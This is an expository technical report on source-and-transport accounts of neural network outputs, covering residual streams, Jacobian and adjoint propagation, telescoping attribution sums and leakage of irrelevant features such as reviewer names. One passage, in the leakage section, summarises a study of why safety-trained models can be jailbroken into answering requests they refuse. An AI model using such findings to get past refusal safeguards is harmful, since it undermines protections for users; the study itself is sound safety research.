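# Source-and-transport accounts of neural network outputs: how a change enters at each layer and is carried to the output

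## Layers, perturbations and the question of where an output change comes from

A source-and-transport account divides a change in a neural network's output among the network's layers. Each part of the change starts as a difference that arises at one layer, called its source. Later layers carry this difference to the output and may amplify, rotate or cancel it along the way. This process is called transport. These accounts belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

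A language model that labels signed product reviews as positive or negative should give the same label whatever the reviewer's name, but in practice names do change sentiment scores. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four collections of online text, replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results with a sentiment model on a scale from −1 to +1. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest score across names averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the collection. In the paper's opening example, "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.60.

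Those names were mentioned in the text and were not the author's own. Sometimes a name does carry meaning. As Prabhakaran and colleagues point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which differences shouldn't matter, because this can't be determined from the network's arithmetic. Even a careful experiment of this kind shows only that the score changes, not where in the network the name came to affect the sentiment.

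### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, whose several heads move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A run is one forward pass of the model on one input, and the internal vectors it produces are its activations.

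Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description that much later work has used. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, then, the stream is just the embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far:

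h_L = h_0 + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_L

Here h_0 is the embedding, w_1 is what layer 1 added, and so on up to layer L. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. In the review example, the reviewer's name is at its own token position and the model's answer comes from the last position. A difference in the name can therefore affect the answer only if some attention head carries that difference to the last position.

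After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "positive" is 3.1 and that of "negative" is 1.4. The logit difference is 1.7, which makes "positive" about five and a half times as probable as "negative". If changing the reviewer's name lowers the difference to 1.2, the drop of 0.5 is the output change to be explained.

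The logit difference is a better quantity to explain than the probability, mainly because logits fit the additive structure of the stream. A component that adds a fixed vector to the stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components do, whereas raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for this reason, and also because anything that raises the "positive" and "negative" logits equally cancels out. However, a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, so the contributions add up simply only if one treats that scale as fixed. The difference can also grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell, so it is useful to look at the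 two logits separately as well.

### Carrying a small change forward and backward

A perturbation is a change to a vector somewhere in the network, whether it comes from a different input or an experimenter adds it directly. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. Multiplying a small perturbation of the input by this matrix gives the approximate change in the layer's output.

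Take a stream with only two coordinates, the first for how favourable the review is and the second for the reviewer's name. Let one layer have the Jacobian J with first row (2, 1) and second row (0, 3). A small change in the name alone is the vector v = (0, 0.1). Carried forward, it becomes

J v = (2 × 0 + 1 × 0.1, 0 × 0 + 3 × 0.1) = (0.1, 0.3).

The layer has tripled the name difference and added a difference of 0.1 in the favourability coordinate, where there was none before. If the output depends only on that coordinate, the output direction is u = (1, 0) and the output changes by 0.1.

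One can get the same 0.1 from the other end. The adjoint is the transposed Jacobian, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and it carries the output's sensitivity back to the layer's input:

Jᵀ u = (2 × 1 + 0 × 0, 1 × 1 + 3 × 0) = (2, 1).

The inner product of (2, 1) with v is again 0.1. The two inner products are always equal because the adjoint Jᵀ is defined as the map for which the inner product of J v with u equals that of v with Jᵀ u (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). The forward product gives all the effects of one perturbation, while the backward product gives the sensitivity of one output to every possible small perturbation. In this example, only favourability matters at the layer's output, but the name also matters at the layer's input, with weight 1.

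With many layers, the forward computation multiplies by the Jacobians in layer order, and the backward computation multiplies by their transposes in reverse order. *You Only Linearize Once* (Radul, Paszke and colleagues, 2022) shows that software can derive the backward computation mechanically by transposing the forward one. When the output is a single number, the backward computation takes much less work, because one pass yields the whole gradient, while the forward computation needs a pass for every input coordinate. In a residual stream, a layer's output is its input plus whatever the layer adds, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of the added part. In the example, that derivative has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). A layer whose addition did not depend on the name would still pass on a name difference unchanged.

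This holds for small changes. Replacing one name with another moves the input between two distant embeddings, and the Jacobian at one may not predict the output at the other. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested the linear approximation in GPT-2-type models by inserting perturbations at chosen layers and token positions. Sensitivities computed in the backward direction predicted the effects on the logit difference, but the effects were linear only within a bounded range.

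### Attribution, ablation and patching

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the input's features, usually one number each. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more widely, for methods that assign scores to input features, training examples or internal components, and argues that all of these methods rely on the same few techniques, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. For the review, an input attribution would give one number to each word and one to the name. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most methods compute such numbers relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting them as causal effects requires assumptions that people rarely state.

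Ablation, a cruder method, sets some activations to zero, or to their average over a dataset, to see how the output changes. If the sentiment score stops depending on the name once a certain attention head is ablated, the head was probably involved. But an activation usually holds many things at once (the language of the text, the fact that it is a review, the name), and ablation removes them all. Other components can also compensate for the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite cases in which backup heads became active after an ablation and restored about 70% of the lost effect, making an important component look minor.

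Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. An experimenter saves the activations from a run on the review signed with one name, then runs the model on the same review signed with another name, replacing a chosen activation with the saved one. Since the two inputs differ only in the name, any shift in the logit difference must come from activations that carry the name difference. Patching activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into an intact one tests whether the behaviour needs them. The two tests can give different results. If a component responds only when two earlier components are both intact, restoring just one of them in the corrupted run does nothing, but corrupting just one in the intact run breaks the behaviour.

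The units in these experiments can be heads, neurons, whole layers or features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, typically as a direction in its activation space. Ideally, a person can name it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct an activation as closely as it can as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 such autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

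### Three comparisons

A change is always a change relative to something, and layer-wise accounts differ in what they compare.

When one model runs on two inputs, the review might stay the same while the signature changes. The weights are identical in both runs, so the difference enters only at the embedding of the name, and everything after that is transport. The transfer worth tracking is between the part of the stream that should decide the answer and the part that should not. In the two-by-two example, the entry of 1 in the top row produces this transfer.

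Two models can give different outputs for the same input. Further training the sentiment model on one shop's reviews, for instance, can flip its label for an old review. Comparing the models before and after is called model diffing, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls "the study of what changed between two models". One method in that paper averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of generic text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) multiplies such differences by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they most strongly represent. Every layer whose weights have changed is a possible source of the output change, since it can add something new to the stream even when its input is unchanged.

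When a single run is split into its components, there is no second run to compare it with, and the question becomes how much each head, MLP or input token contributed to the logit difference of 1.7. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides every hidden state into parts, holds the attention scores and MLP activations fixed at their values in the actual run, and passes the parts through the remaining layers. The parts add up exactly to the logit. In one illustration, the model completes a sentence about an artist in Berlin with "Germany", and the token "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48. However, an MLP neuron responds to the whole stream at once, so the method needs a rule for dividing the neuron's output among the parts. A different rule would give different shares with the same total.

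### What an input-level attribution leaves open

Attribution to the input can be very good at identifying which tokens influence a prediction. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) treats the network from token embeddings to final vector as one function, takes its Jacobian for each token, and measures how strongly a small change to that token could move the output in a chosen direction. One backward pass gives the score of every token. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the method traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The paper also tests the scores by zeroing out the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and recording how far the probability of the correct word falls. Its best variant did significantly better than the best established method in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

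Applied to the review, the method would return a number for the reviewer's name, and a large number would be a good reason to worry. But Liu and colleagues list "architecture-blindness" among its limitations, and this limitation applies to any attribution that depends only on the function from input to output. Two networks can give identical logits for every input but handle the name differently. One might mix the name into the sentiment at layer 3 and pass the result along, while the other keeps the name separate until the second-to-last layer. Because they compute the same function, they have the same derivatives and must receive the same scores, even though repairing them would mean working in quite different places.

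An activation saved at layer 10 already contains the effects of layers 1 to 9, so a successful patch there doesn't show that anything arose at that layer. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" from the combination. Patching in the neuron's output alone restores "Prize", even though that output depends on the head having copied "Nobel" first.

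In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) asks between which two layers a model produces the probability of its answer in a single run. For a small Llama model asked for the capital of Vietnam, Nguyen applied the final readout to the stream at successive depths and credited each layer with the increase in probability. About 0.96 of the probability of the token "capital" was readable by layer 12, whereas 0.59 of the probability of the second half of "Hanoi" appeared only at layer 16, the last. Successive differences of any quantity add up exactly to its total change, so the fact that these increases do is no evidence that the readout was the right one. Nguyen acknowledges that the method ignores whatever a layer contributes through the layers above it. The method therefore shows at which layer an answer becomes readable but does not measure transport.

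A source-and-transport account has to describe both the differences that arise at each layer and how later layers carry them to the output. For the review, it has to show at which layers a difference in the name became a difference in sentiment, how much arose at each, and what the later layers did to it before it reached the output.

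## The exact identity: local differences carried through later layers

Take two runs through networks with the same number of layers, and let d(l) be the difference between their residual streams after l layers. The next layer transforms the difference it receives. It may also introduce a new one, for example because its weights differ between the two runs or because an experimenter adds a vector to the stream at that point. As long as the differences are small enough for the layer's Jacobian J(l) to describe what happens to them,

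d(l+1) = J(l) d(l) + s(l).

Here J(l) d(l) is the inherited difference after transport through the layer, and s(l) is the layer's own source. Substituting each step into the next gives, for three layers,

d(1) = J(0) d(0) + s(0)

d(2) = J(1) J(0) d(0) + J(1) s(0) + s(1)

d(3) = J(2) J(1) J(0) d(0) + J(2) J(1) s(0) + J(2) s(1) + s(2)

Each source appears exactly once, multiplied by the Jacobians of all later layers. The input difference, d(0), behaves like a source that passes through every layer. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez write the same recursion for continuous depth, and in their version a patch is a source at one depth and one token position.

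The two-coordinate review model can serve as an example again, with favourability first and the reviewer's name second. Its layer had a Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). Add a second layer with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and start from the same name difference d(0) = (0, 0.1). Suppose that someone has also retrained the model, so that the first layer has the source s(0) = (0.1, −0.1) and the second has s(1) = (−0.1, 0). Then

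d(1) = (0.1, 0.3) + (0.1, −0.1) = (0.2, 0.2)

d(2) = (0.6, 0.2) + (−0.1, 0) = (0.5, 0.2)

Favourability changes by 0.5. When we carry the three parts separately, the name contributes 0.7, the first layer's source −0.1 and the second layer's source −0.1. The first layer's source raised favourability by 0.1, but it also lowered the name coordinate by 0.1, and the second layer adds twice the name coordinate to favourability. So a source's contribution at the output can differ in size, and even in sign, from its effect where it arises.

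Early sources pass through the most layers, so their effect on the output can be either negligible or dominant. *Analysis of error propagation in the RK3GL2 method* (2024), a study of a solver for differential equations, works through the recursion with single numbers and points out that when the transport factors exceed one in magnitude, the very first error may contribute the most. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, apply the recursion to training, with successive weight updates in place of layers, and compare two runs that differ in a single gradient and use the same data afterwards. In a simplified model of the optimiser, the difference between the runs can grow for several updates before dying out.

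### Adding up forward and backward

Usually the quantity of interest is a single number, such as the logit difference, which is the inner product of an output direction u with the final difference d(L). The forward method carries every source to the output and then takes the inner product with u. The backward method starts from u and carries the sensitivity down through the layers with the adjoints:

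λ(L) = u, and λ(l) = J(l)ᵀ λ(l+1).

The contribution of the source s(l) is then λ(l+1) · s(l). To see that this gives the same total, take the inner product of λ(l+1) with both sides of the recursion:

λ(l+1) · d(l+1) = λ(l+1) · J(l) d(l) + λ(l+1) · s(l) = λ(l) · d(l) + λ(l+1) · s(l).

The inner product of sensitivity and difference therefore changes from one layer to the next only by the contribution of that layer's source. Where there is no source it stays constant, however much the two vectors change. Adding up all the steps gives

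u · d(L) = λ(0) · d(0) + λ(1) · s(0) + … + λ(L) · s(L−1).

In the example, λ(2) = (1, 0), λ(1) = (1, 2) and λ(0) = (2, 7). The contributions are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 for the name, 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for the first layer's source and −0.1 for the second layer's. The two methods agree for each source as well as in total, because one can move the Jacobians across the inner product one at a time. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on optimisation with differential equations, gives an example from geophysics. Programs that reconstruct underground structure from seismic recordings do the backward sweep by running their wave simulation backward in time, with the mismatch between simulated and recorded waves as the source.

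Finding the separate contributions takes much less computation working backward than forward. Suppose a network has 32 layers, and we want the contributions of the input and of each layer's source to one logit difference. Carrying each one forward separately takes 32 multiplications by a Jacobian for the input difference, 31 for the first layer's source, and so on down to none for the last layer's, or 528 in total. Working backward takes 32 multiplications and 33 inner products, but requires keeping the run's activations in memory. If we want only the total, a single forward sweep of 32 multiplications is enough, because each source can be added to the running difference as it arises.

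However, the forward method produces whole vectors, which the unembedding converts into effects on every logit, while the backward method must be rerun for each output. With 32 layers, the forward method takes less computation from about 17 outputs on. But the sensitivities λ don't depend on the sources, so one backward sweep can estimate the effect of any small source in the network. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez give this as a reason to prefer sensitivities to exhaustive patching, in which the number of experiments grows with the number of layers, tokens, components and directions.

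### The telescoping sum

When differences are large, Jacobians are no longer accurate, but there is an exact sum that doesn't need them. Let the original network have the layers f₁, f₂, …, f_L and the altered network the layers g₁, g₂, …, g_L, and give both the same input. Now build a series of hybrid networks. The hybrid H(k) uses the altered versions of the first k layers and the original versions of the rest, so H(0) is the original network and H(L) is the altered one. Writing H(k) for the hybrid's output as well,

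H(L) − H(0) = [H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(L) − H(L−1)].

The sum telescopes because every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the two ends. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single layer. H(k) and H(k−1) both pass the altered run's state a to layer k, where H(k) computes g_k(a) and H(k−1) computes f_k(a). The source is g_k(a) − f_k(a), and the original layers above k carry it to the output. Transport now means running those layers twice, once with the source and once without, and subtracting the results. The identity holds for alterations of any size, and the layers need not be smooth.

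A network of three layers that each act on a single number is enough to show how this works:

| | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2h | h² | 3h |
| Altered | 2h + 0.1 | 1.1h² | 3h − 0.2 |

With input 1, the original run has intermediate values 2 and 4 and output 12. The altered run has intermediate values 2.1 and 4.851 and output 14.353. The change in output to explain is 2.353.

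Altering the layers from the bottom up gives sources on the altered run, which the original layers carry:

- At the first layer, the source is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. The original squaring layer turns this into 2.1² − 2² = 0.41, and the original third layer turns that into 1.23.
- The second layer receives 2.1, so its source is 1.1 × 4.41 − 4.41 = 0.441. The original third layer triples it to 1.323.
- The third layer's source is −0.2, and no layer comes after it.

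These add up to 1.23 + 1.323 − 0.2 = 2.353.

One can equally well alter the layers from the top down. The sources then arise on the original run, and altered layers carry them:

- The first layer's source is again 0.1. The altered squaring layer turns it into 1.1 × 4.41 − 1.1 × 4 = 0.451, and the altered third layer turns that into 1.353, since its constant −0.2 cancels in the subtraction.
- The second layer now receives 2, so its source is 4.4 − 4 = 0.4, which becomes 1.2.
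- The third layer's source is −0.2 as before.

These add up to 1.353 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.353. Both sums are exact, but the largest contribution comes from the second layer in the bottom-up sum and from the first layer in the top-down sum.

The disagreement comes from an interaction term. Altering only the first layer changes the output by 1.23, altering only the second changes it by 1.2, and altering only the third changes it by −0.2. These changes sum to 2.23. The remaining 0.123 appears only when the first two alterations are both present, because the altered second layer increases everything it receives by a tenth, including the extra 0.41 caused by the first layer's alteration. A tenth of 0.41, multiplied by 3, is 0.123. The bottom-up order assigns all of this 0.123 to the second layer, and the top-down order assigns it all to the first.

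| Rule | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on the altered run, original layers carry them | 1.23 | 1.323 | −0.2 | 2.353 |
| Sources on the original run, altered layers carry them | 1.353 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.353 |
| Average of the two | 1.2915 | 1.2615 | −0.2 | 2.353 |
| Sources on the original run, its Jacobians carry them | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

The last row shows the linear recursion, which misses 0.153 of the change, of which 0.123 is the interaction and 0.03 comes from the curvature of the squaring layer. It assigns equal contributions to the first two layers, so their ranking in each exact sum depends entirely on which layer is assigned the part that the linear sum omits.

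The effects of the two layers can be compared by measuring both in the same starting network, which the exact sums don't do. In the bottom-up order, 1.23 is the effect of altering the first layer in the original network, while 1.323 is the effect of altering the second layer after the first has already been altered. Installing one altered layer in the original network gives 1.23 for the first layer and 1.2 for the second. Restoring one original layer in the altered network removes 1.353 for the first and 1.323 for the second. The first layer has a slightly larger effect in both comparisons. However, contributions measured this way no longer add up to the total change, since the three installations sum to 2.23 and the three restorations to 2.476.

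### The same identity in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts had this identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. A program that solves a differential equation moves forward in small steps, and each step introduces a small local error. The global error is the gap between the computed solution and the true one at the end. Let φ be the exact solution over one step and ψ the program's approximation to it, and let Y(n) be the true value after n steps and y(n) the computed one. Makazaga and Murua (2003), in *New Runge–Kutta based schemes for ODEs with cheap global error estimation*, write the global error e(n) = y(n) − Y(n) as

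e(n) = [φ(y(n−1)) − φ(Y(n−1))] + [ψ(y(n−1)) − φ(y(n−1))].

The first bracket is the previous global error carried forward by one exact step, and the second is the new local error. This is the bottom-up order from the example, with the exact equation as the original network and the program as the altered one. Textbooks call the accompanying picture Lady Windermere's fan, after Oscar Wilde's play. The picture shows the exact solution from each computed point up to the final time. These curves spread out like the ribs of a fan, and the gaps between neighbouring curves at the final time are the transported local errors.

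This distinction is useful for choosing step sizes. When errors grow exponentially, most of the increase in global error at a late step comes from errors made much earlier, so keeping the new local errors very small helps little. Makazaga and Murua therefore let the program take larger steps as the inherited error grows. On one test problem, the orbit of a body under the gravity of two others, this worked better than the usual way of choosing step sizes.

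Numerical analysts also have to choose an order. The RK3GL2 analysis measures local errors at the true solution and carries them with the approximate method, which corresponds to the top-down order. The choice can affect what one can prove. Bounding the global error requires a limit on how much the transport amplifies each local error, and the exact equation and the approximate method may amplify errors very differently. Feischl, Lasser and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized dynamical parametric approximation*, study approximations to differential equations by, among other things, neural networks whose weights change over time. In their method, small errors in the initial weights can grow exponentially, and can grow faster when the regularisation is weaker. One of their bounds on the solution error avoids this problem by using the growth rate of the exact equation.

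In continuous time the telescoping sum becomes an integral, the Alekseev–Gröbner formula. Let the original equation be x′ = μ(t, x), and let Y be a path that follows some altered equation from the same starting point. Follow Y up to time s, then switch to the original equation until the final time T, and call the end value X(s). This is the hybrid network again, with a switch point that can move continuously. X(0) is the original result and X(T) is the altered one. The formula is

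X(0) − X(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(s) [μ(s, Y(s)) − Y′(s)] ds.

The bracket is the source at time s, the difference between the two rates of change. P(s) is the transport, the derivative of the original equation's end value with respect to its state at time s, evaluated at Y(s). Although P is a derivative, the formula is exact for nonlinear equations, because the source adds only an infinitesimal change at each instant. A network's layers are finite steps, so a formula that uses a Jacobian taken at one point is not guaranteed to be exact.

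*On the Alekseev-Gröbner formula in Banach spaces* (2018) describes the formula as a well-known tool for finding how a perturbation affects an equation's solution. The formula also covers the errors of numerical methods, which count as perturbations. In *On the Itô-Alekseev-Gröbner formula for stochastic differential equations*, Hudde, Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2018) extend it from the final state to any sufficiently smooth function of that state. A logit computed from a residual stream is this kind of function. They also extend the formula to equations with random noise, using a proof that starts from a telescoping sum. The random case is harder because each term depends on both the past of the altered path, through the source, and the future of the original path, through the transport.

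The simplest case shows that the dependence on order survives in continuous time. Hudde and colleagues give it as

eᵃᵗ − eᵇᵗ = ∫₀ᵗ eᵃ⁽ᵗ⁻ˢ⁾ (a − b) eᵇˢ ds.

Here the original quantity grows at rate a and the altered one at rate b. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and t = 1, the total is about 1.07. The integrand falls from 1.36 at the start to 0.82 at the end, which makes the earliest moments look most important. Swapping a and b in the integrand's two exponentials gives another valid formula with the same total, but its integrand rises from 0.82 to 1.36. The alteration is the same at every moment, so whether its early or late part seems to matter more depends only on which exponential contains which rate.

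### Choosing an order

Sometimes the subject matter gives a reason to substitute in a particular order. Long, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *A mathematical theory and governed graph architecture*, use the same kind of stepwise substitution to divide up the errors of ecosystem models, and prove that it is exact without any linear approximation or assumption of independence. They substitute first for errors in running the program, then for those from time steps, from coarse spatial grids, and finally from the equations for the biological processes. They use this order because a mismatch can count as evidence about the biology only after the other three kinds of error have been dealt with. A network computes its layers in order, but that order gives no reason to start altering layers from the bottom rather than the top, or the reverse.

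*Beyond Outliers* (2025) averages the two orders, in line with the Shapley principle, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. It compares networks with quantized copies, whose weights and activations have lower numerical precision, and splits the difference after each module into a part from the changed input and a part from the changed module. The paper calls both orders valid but says that they "reflect different assumptions about the order of the perturbations". In the three-layer example, averaging gives 1.2915 to the first layer and 1.2615 to the second. This treats the alterations evenly, but splitting the interaction in half is still a convention.

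The squared length of a + b is the squared length of a, plus that of b, plus twice their inner product. *Beyond Outliers* therefore includes a third term, alongside the inherited and newly introduced parts, when it reports the size of the error. In its networks of 760 million parameters, the inherited part dominated in nearly every module, and the other two terms were minor.

One can check how much the order matters in a real model. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, compared the 64-layer language model Qwen3-32B with a copy whose weights had 4-bit precision, on the same inputs. They had noticed that the error a layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits, cancelling part of the inherited error. They wanted to know whether the changed weights cause this cancellation directly or whether it comes from the layer's response to the inherited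 error. In this report's terms, the weights' direct effect is the source and the layer's response is part of transport.

When the quantized layers carried the inherited error, the response accounted for 99.9% of the cancelling effect. When the original layers carried it, the response contributed −0.1118 and the direct effect +0.0013, for a total of −0.1105 on the paper's scale. The direct effect was on average 84% as large as the response, but it contributed little to the cancellation because it had no consistent direction relative to the inherited error. The conclusion that the cancellation happens in transport therefore holds whichever layers carry the error.

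Order often matters less for small alterations, partly because an interaction is roughly a product of two changes. Making all three alterations in the toy network ten times smaller shrinks the contributions of the first two layers about tenfold, to around 0.12, but shrinks the interaction about a hundredfold, to 0.0012. The ranking still flips, with contributions of 0.1203 and 0.1212 from the bottom up, and 0.1215 and 0.12 from the top down. The two layers' contributions are equal to first order, so even a very small interaction determines which ranks higher. In Chen and colleagues' case, the gap between the two parts was far too wide for a small interaction to change the ranking. Computing both orders and comparing the results is an easy precaution, and a ranking that changes with the order shouldn't count as a finding about the network.

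### One model and two inputs

So far, every source has come from an altered layer or from an experimenter. When one unchanged model runs on two inputs, f_k and g_k are the same function at every layer, so every source g_k(a) − f_k(a) is zero. For example, with inputs 1 and 1.05, the three original layers produce the states 2 and 2.1, then 4 and 4.41, then 12 and 13.23. The difference grows from 0.05 at the input to 0.1, 0.41 and 1.23, all of it transported from the input.

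For the review signed with two different names, the exact identity has only one term, the difference between the names' embeddings, carried to the output. We therefore can't tell from the identity alone at which layer the name began to affect the sentiment.

Sources inside the network appear only when we choose a rule for splitting the state, or the computation, into a part to follow and a part to treat as external. One such rule is projection onto a subspace. In the two-coordinate model, this means following only favourability and treating whatever the name contributes to it as a source.

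Another rule is to freeze part of the computation at the values it had in one of the runs, as some methods do with attention patterns. Changes are then transported through the frozen network, and if the frozen part actually changed between runs, any effect of that change counts as a source. Liu and Li do this for networks whose units switch on and off. Suppose a unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and its input goes from −0.1 in one run to 0.3 in the other. With the unit frozen in its off state, transport gives no change in its output. The actual change is 0.3, so the switching is a source of 0.3.

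One can also keep the Jacobian as the definition of transport and count the nonlinear remainder as a source, meaning whatever the Jacobian gets wrong. Liu and Li combine the two rules. After the one gradient in which their two training runs differ, both runs go through identical updates, so they are in the same position as one model with two inputs. They write the difference between the runs at each step as

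δx(s+1) = A(s) δx(s) + r_smooth(s) + r_switch(s).

A(s) is the Jacobian of the update, r_smooth is the remainder from curvature, and r_switch is the effect of units that switch. This recursion is exact, unlike the one with the Jacobian alone. Unrolling it gives the whole error of the linear prediction as a sum of transported remainders, plus a remainder from the step where the differing gradient entered.

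The size and sign of such a source depend on where one evaluates the Jacobian. In the toy network with inputs 1 and 1.05, the squaring layer turns a difference of 0.1 into one of 0.41. Its slope at 2, the state in the first run, is 4, so transport accounts for 0.4 and the layer gets a source of 0.01, which adds 0.03 to the output. Its slope at 2.1, the state in the second run, is 4.2, so transport accounts for 0.42 and the source is −0.01. The slope halfway between these, 4.1, accounts for the full 0.41, so the source is zero. For a squaring layer, this halfway slope is also the average slope between the two states, the kind of average that the attribution method integrated gradients uses.

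## Leakage: how a change that should not matter reaches the output

When one model is given the same review under two names, the exact identity attributes the whole change in output to the names' embeddings. To find the layers at which the name began to affect the sentiment, we must separate the directions that should decide the answer from those that shouldn't. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) do this in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* with a subspace of the input that represents one concept. They prove that the output's sensitivity to everything outside the subspace is an exact sum of contributions from the layers. They applied this to safety-trained language models that answer requests they should refuse, and found that the shift from refusing to answering aligns mostly with a part of the refusal decision that doesn't depend on the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. The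 linear algebra works for any concept, including the sentiment of a review.

### Splitting the sensitivity

Let U(0) be the subspace of input directions that change the sentiment. The input is one long vector of the embeddings at all token positions, so the name and the rest of the review occupy different coordinates. We assume that a small perturbation perpendicular to U(0) does not change the sentiment, and ideally it would not change the answer either.

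A change in sentiment that enters a layer along the direction v leaves it along J(l)v. We therefore push the whole subspace forward with the Jacobians:

U(l+1) = J(l) U(l).

Sensitivity goes the other way. Write Y for the output direction, which was u in the previous section. As before, λ(L) = Y and λ(l) = J(l)ᵀ λ(l+1). At every layer, split the sensitivity into two perpendicular parts,

λ(l) = A(l) + R(l),

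where A(l) is the projection of λ(l) onto U(l) and R(l) is the remainder. If a small name difference d(0) is perpendicular to U(0), then A(0) · d(0) is zero and the output changes by R(0) · d(0). If R(0) is zero, no small change that leaves the sentiment alone can affect the output, at least to first order.

### The recursion and its proof

To find out where R(0) comes from, carry both parts of the sensitivity back through one layer:

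λ(l) = J(l)ᵀ A(l+1) + J(l)ᵀ R(l+1).

R(l) is the part of this sum outside U(l). The first term contributes the leakage source,

B(l) = the part of J(l)ᵀ A(l+1) outside U(l).

This is sensitivity that lies inside the concept subspace at the layer's output and outside it at the layer's input. The second term needs no projection at all. For any v in U(l), the definition of the adjoint gives

J(l)ᵀ R(l+1) · v = R(l+1) · J(l)v = 0,

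because J(l)v lies in U(l+1) and R(l+1) is perpendicular to everything in U(l+1). So J(l)ᵀ R(l+1) is already entirely outside U(l), and

R(l) = B(l) + J(l)ᵀ R(l+1).

This has the same form as the linear recursion for differences, but it runs from the output to the input. It starts from R(L), the part of Y outside U(L), which is the terminal source. Substituting one step into the next gives

R(0) = B(0) + J(0)ᵀ B(1) + J(0)ᵀ J(1)ᵀ B(2) + … + J(0)ᵀ ⋯ J(L−1)ᵀ R(L).

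The proof relies on pushing U forward with the same Jacobians that carry the sensitivity back. It would fail if someone fitted a new sentiment subspace at each layer, for example by training a classifier on that layer's activations.

Suppose a layer copies favourability into the second coordinate, with Jacobian rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and U(0) is the first axis. The layer sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), so U(1) is the diagonal. Y = (0, 1) then splits into A(1) = (0.5, 0.5) and R(1) = (−0.5, 0.5). Pulling these back gives a leakage source of (0, 0.5) and a transported terminal source of (0, 0.5), which sum to the correct R(0) = (0, 1). Keeping the first axis as U(1) would eliminate the leakage source, but the recursion would give R(0) = (1, 1), which has a component inside U(0). Projecting again after every step would fix this, but the transport would no longer consist only of the network's own Jacobians.

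### A layer that mixes the name into the sentiment

Suppose a layer adds the name coordinate to favourability and leaves the name coordinate unchanged. Its Jacobian J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and its adjoint has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). U is the first axis both before and after the layer.

If the output depends only on favourability, then Y = (1, 0). All of Y lies inside U, so there is no terminal source. The adjoint maps (1, 0) to (1, 1). The part of (1, 1) outside U is the leakage source (0, 1), so the output is sensitive to the name only through leakage.

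If the output also subtracts the name coordinate, then Y = (1, −1). The part inside U is again (1, 0), so the leakage source is still (0, 1). There is now also a terminal source, (0, −1), which the adjoint leaves unchanged.

| Output direction Y | Leakage source | Terminal source, carried to the input | R(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

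In the second row the name has no net effect. Raising the name coordinate by 0.1 raises favourability by 0.1, and the output then subtracts 0.1 for the name itself.

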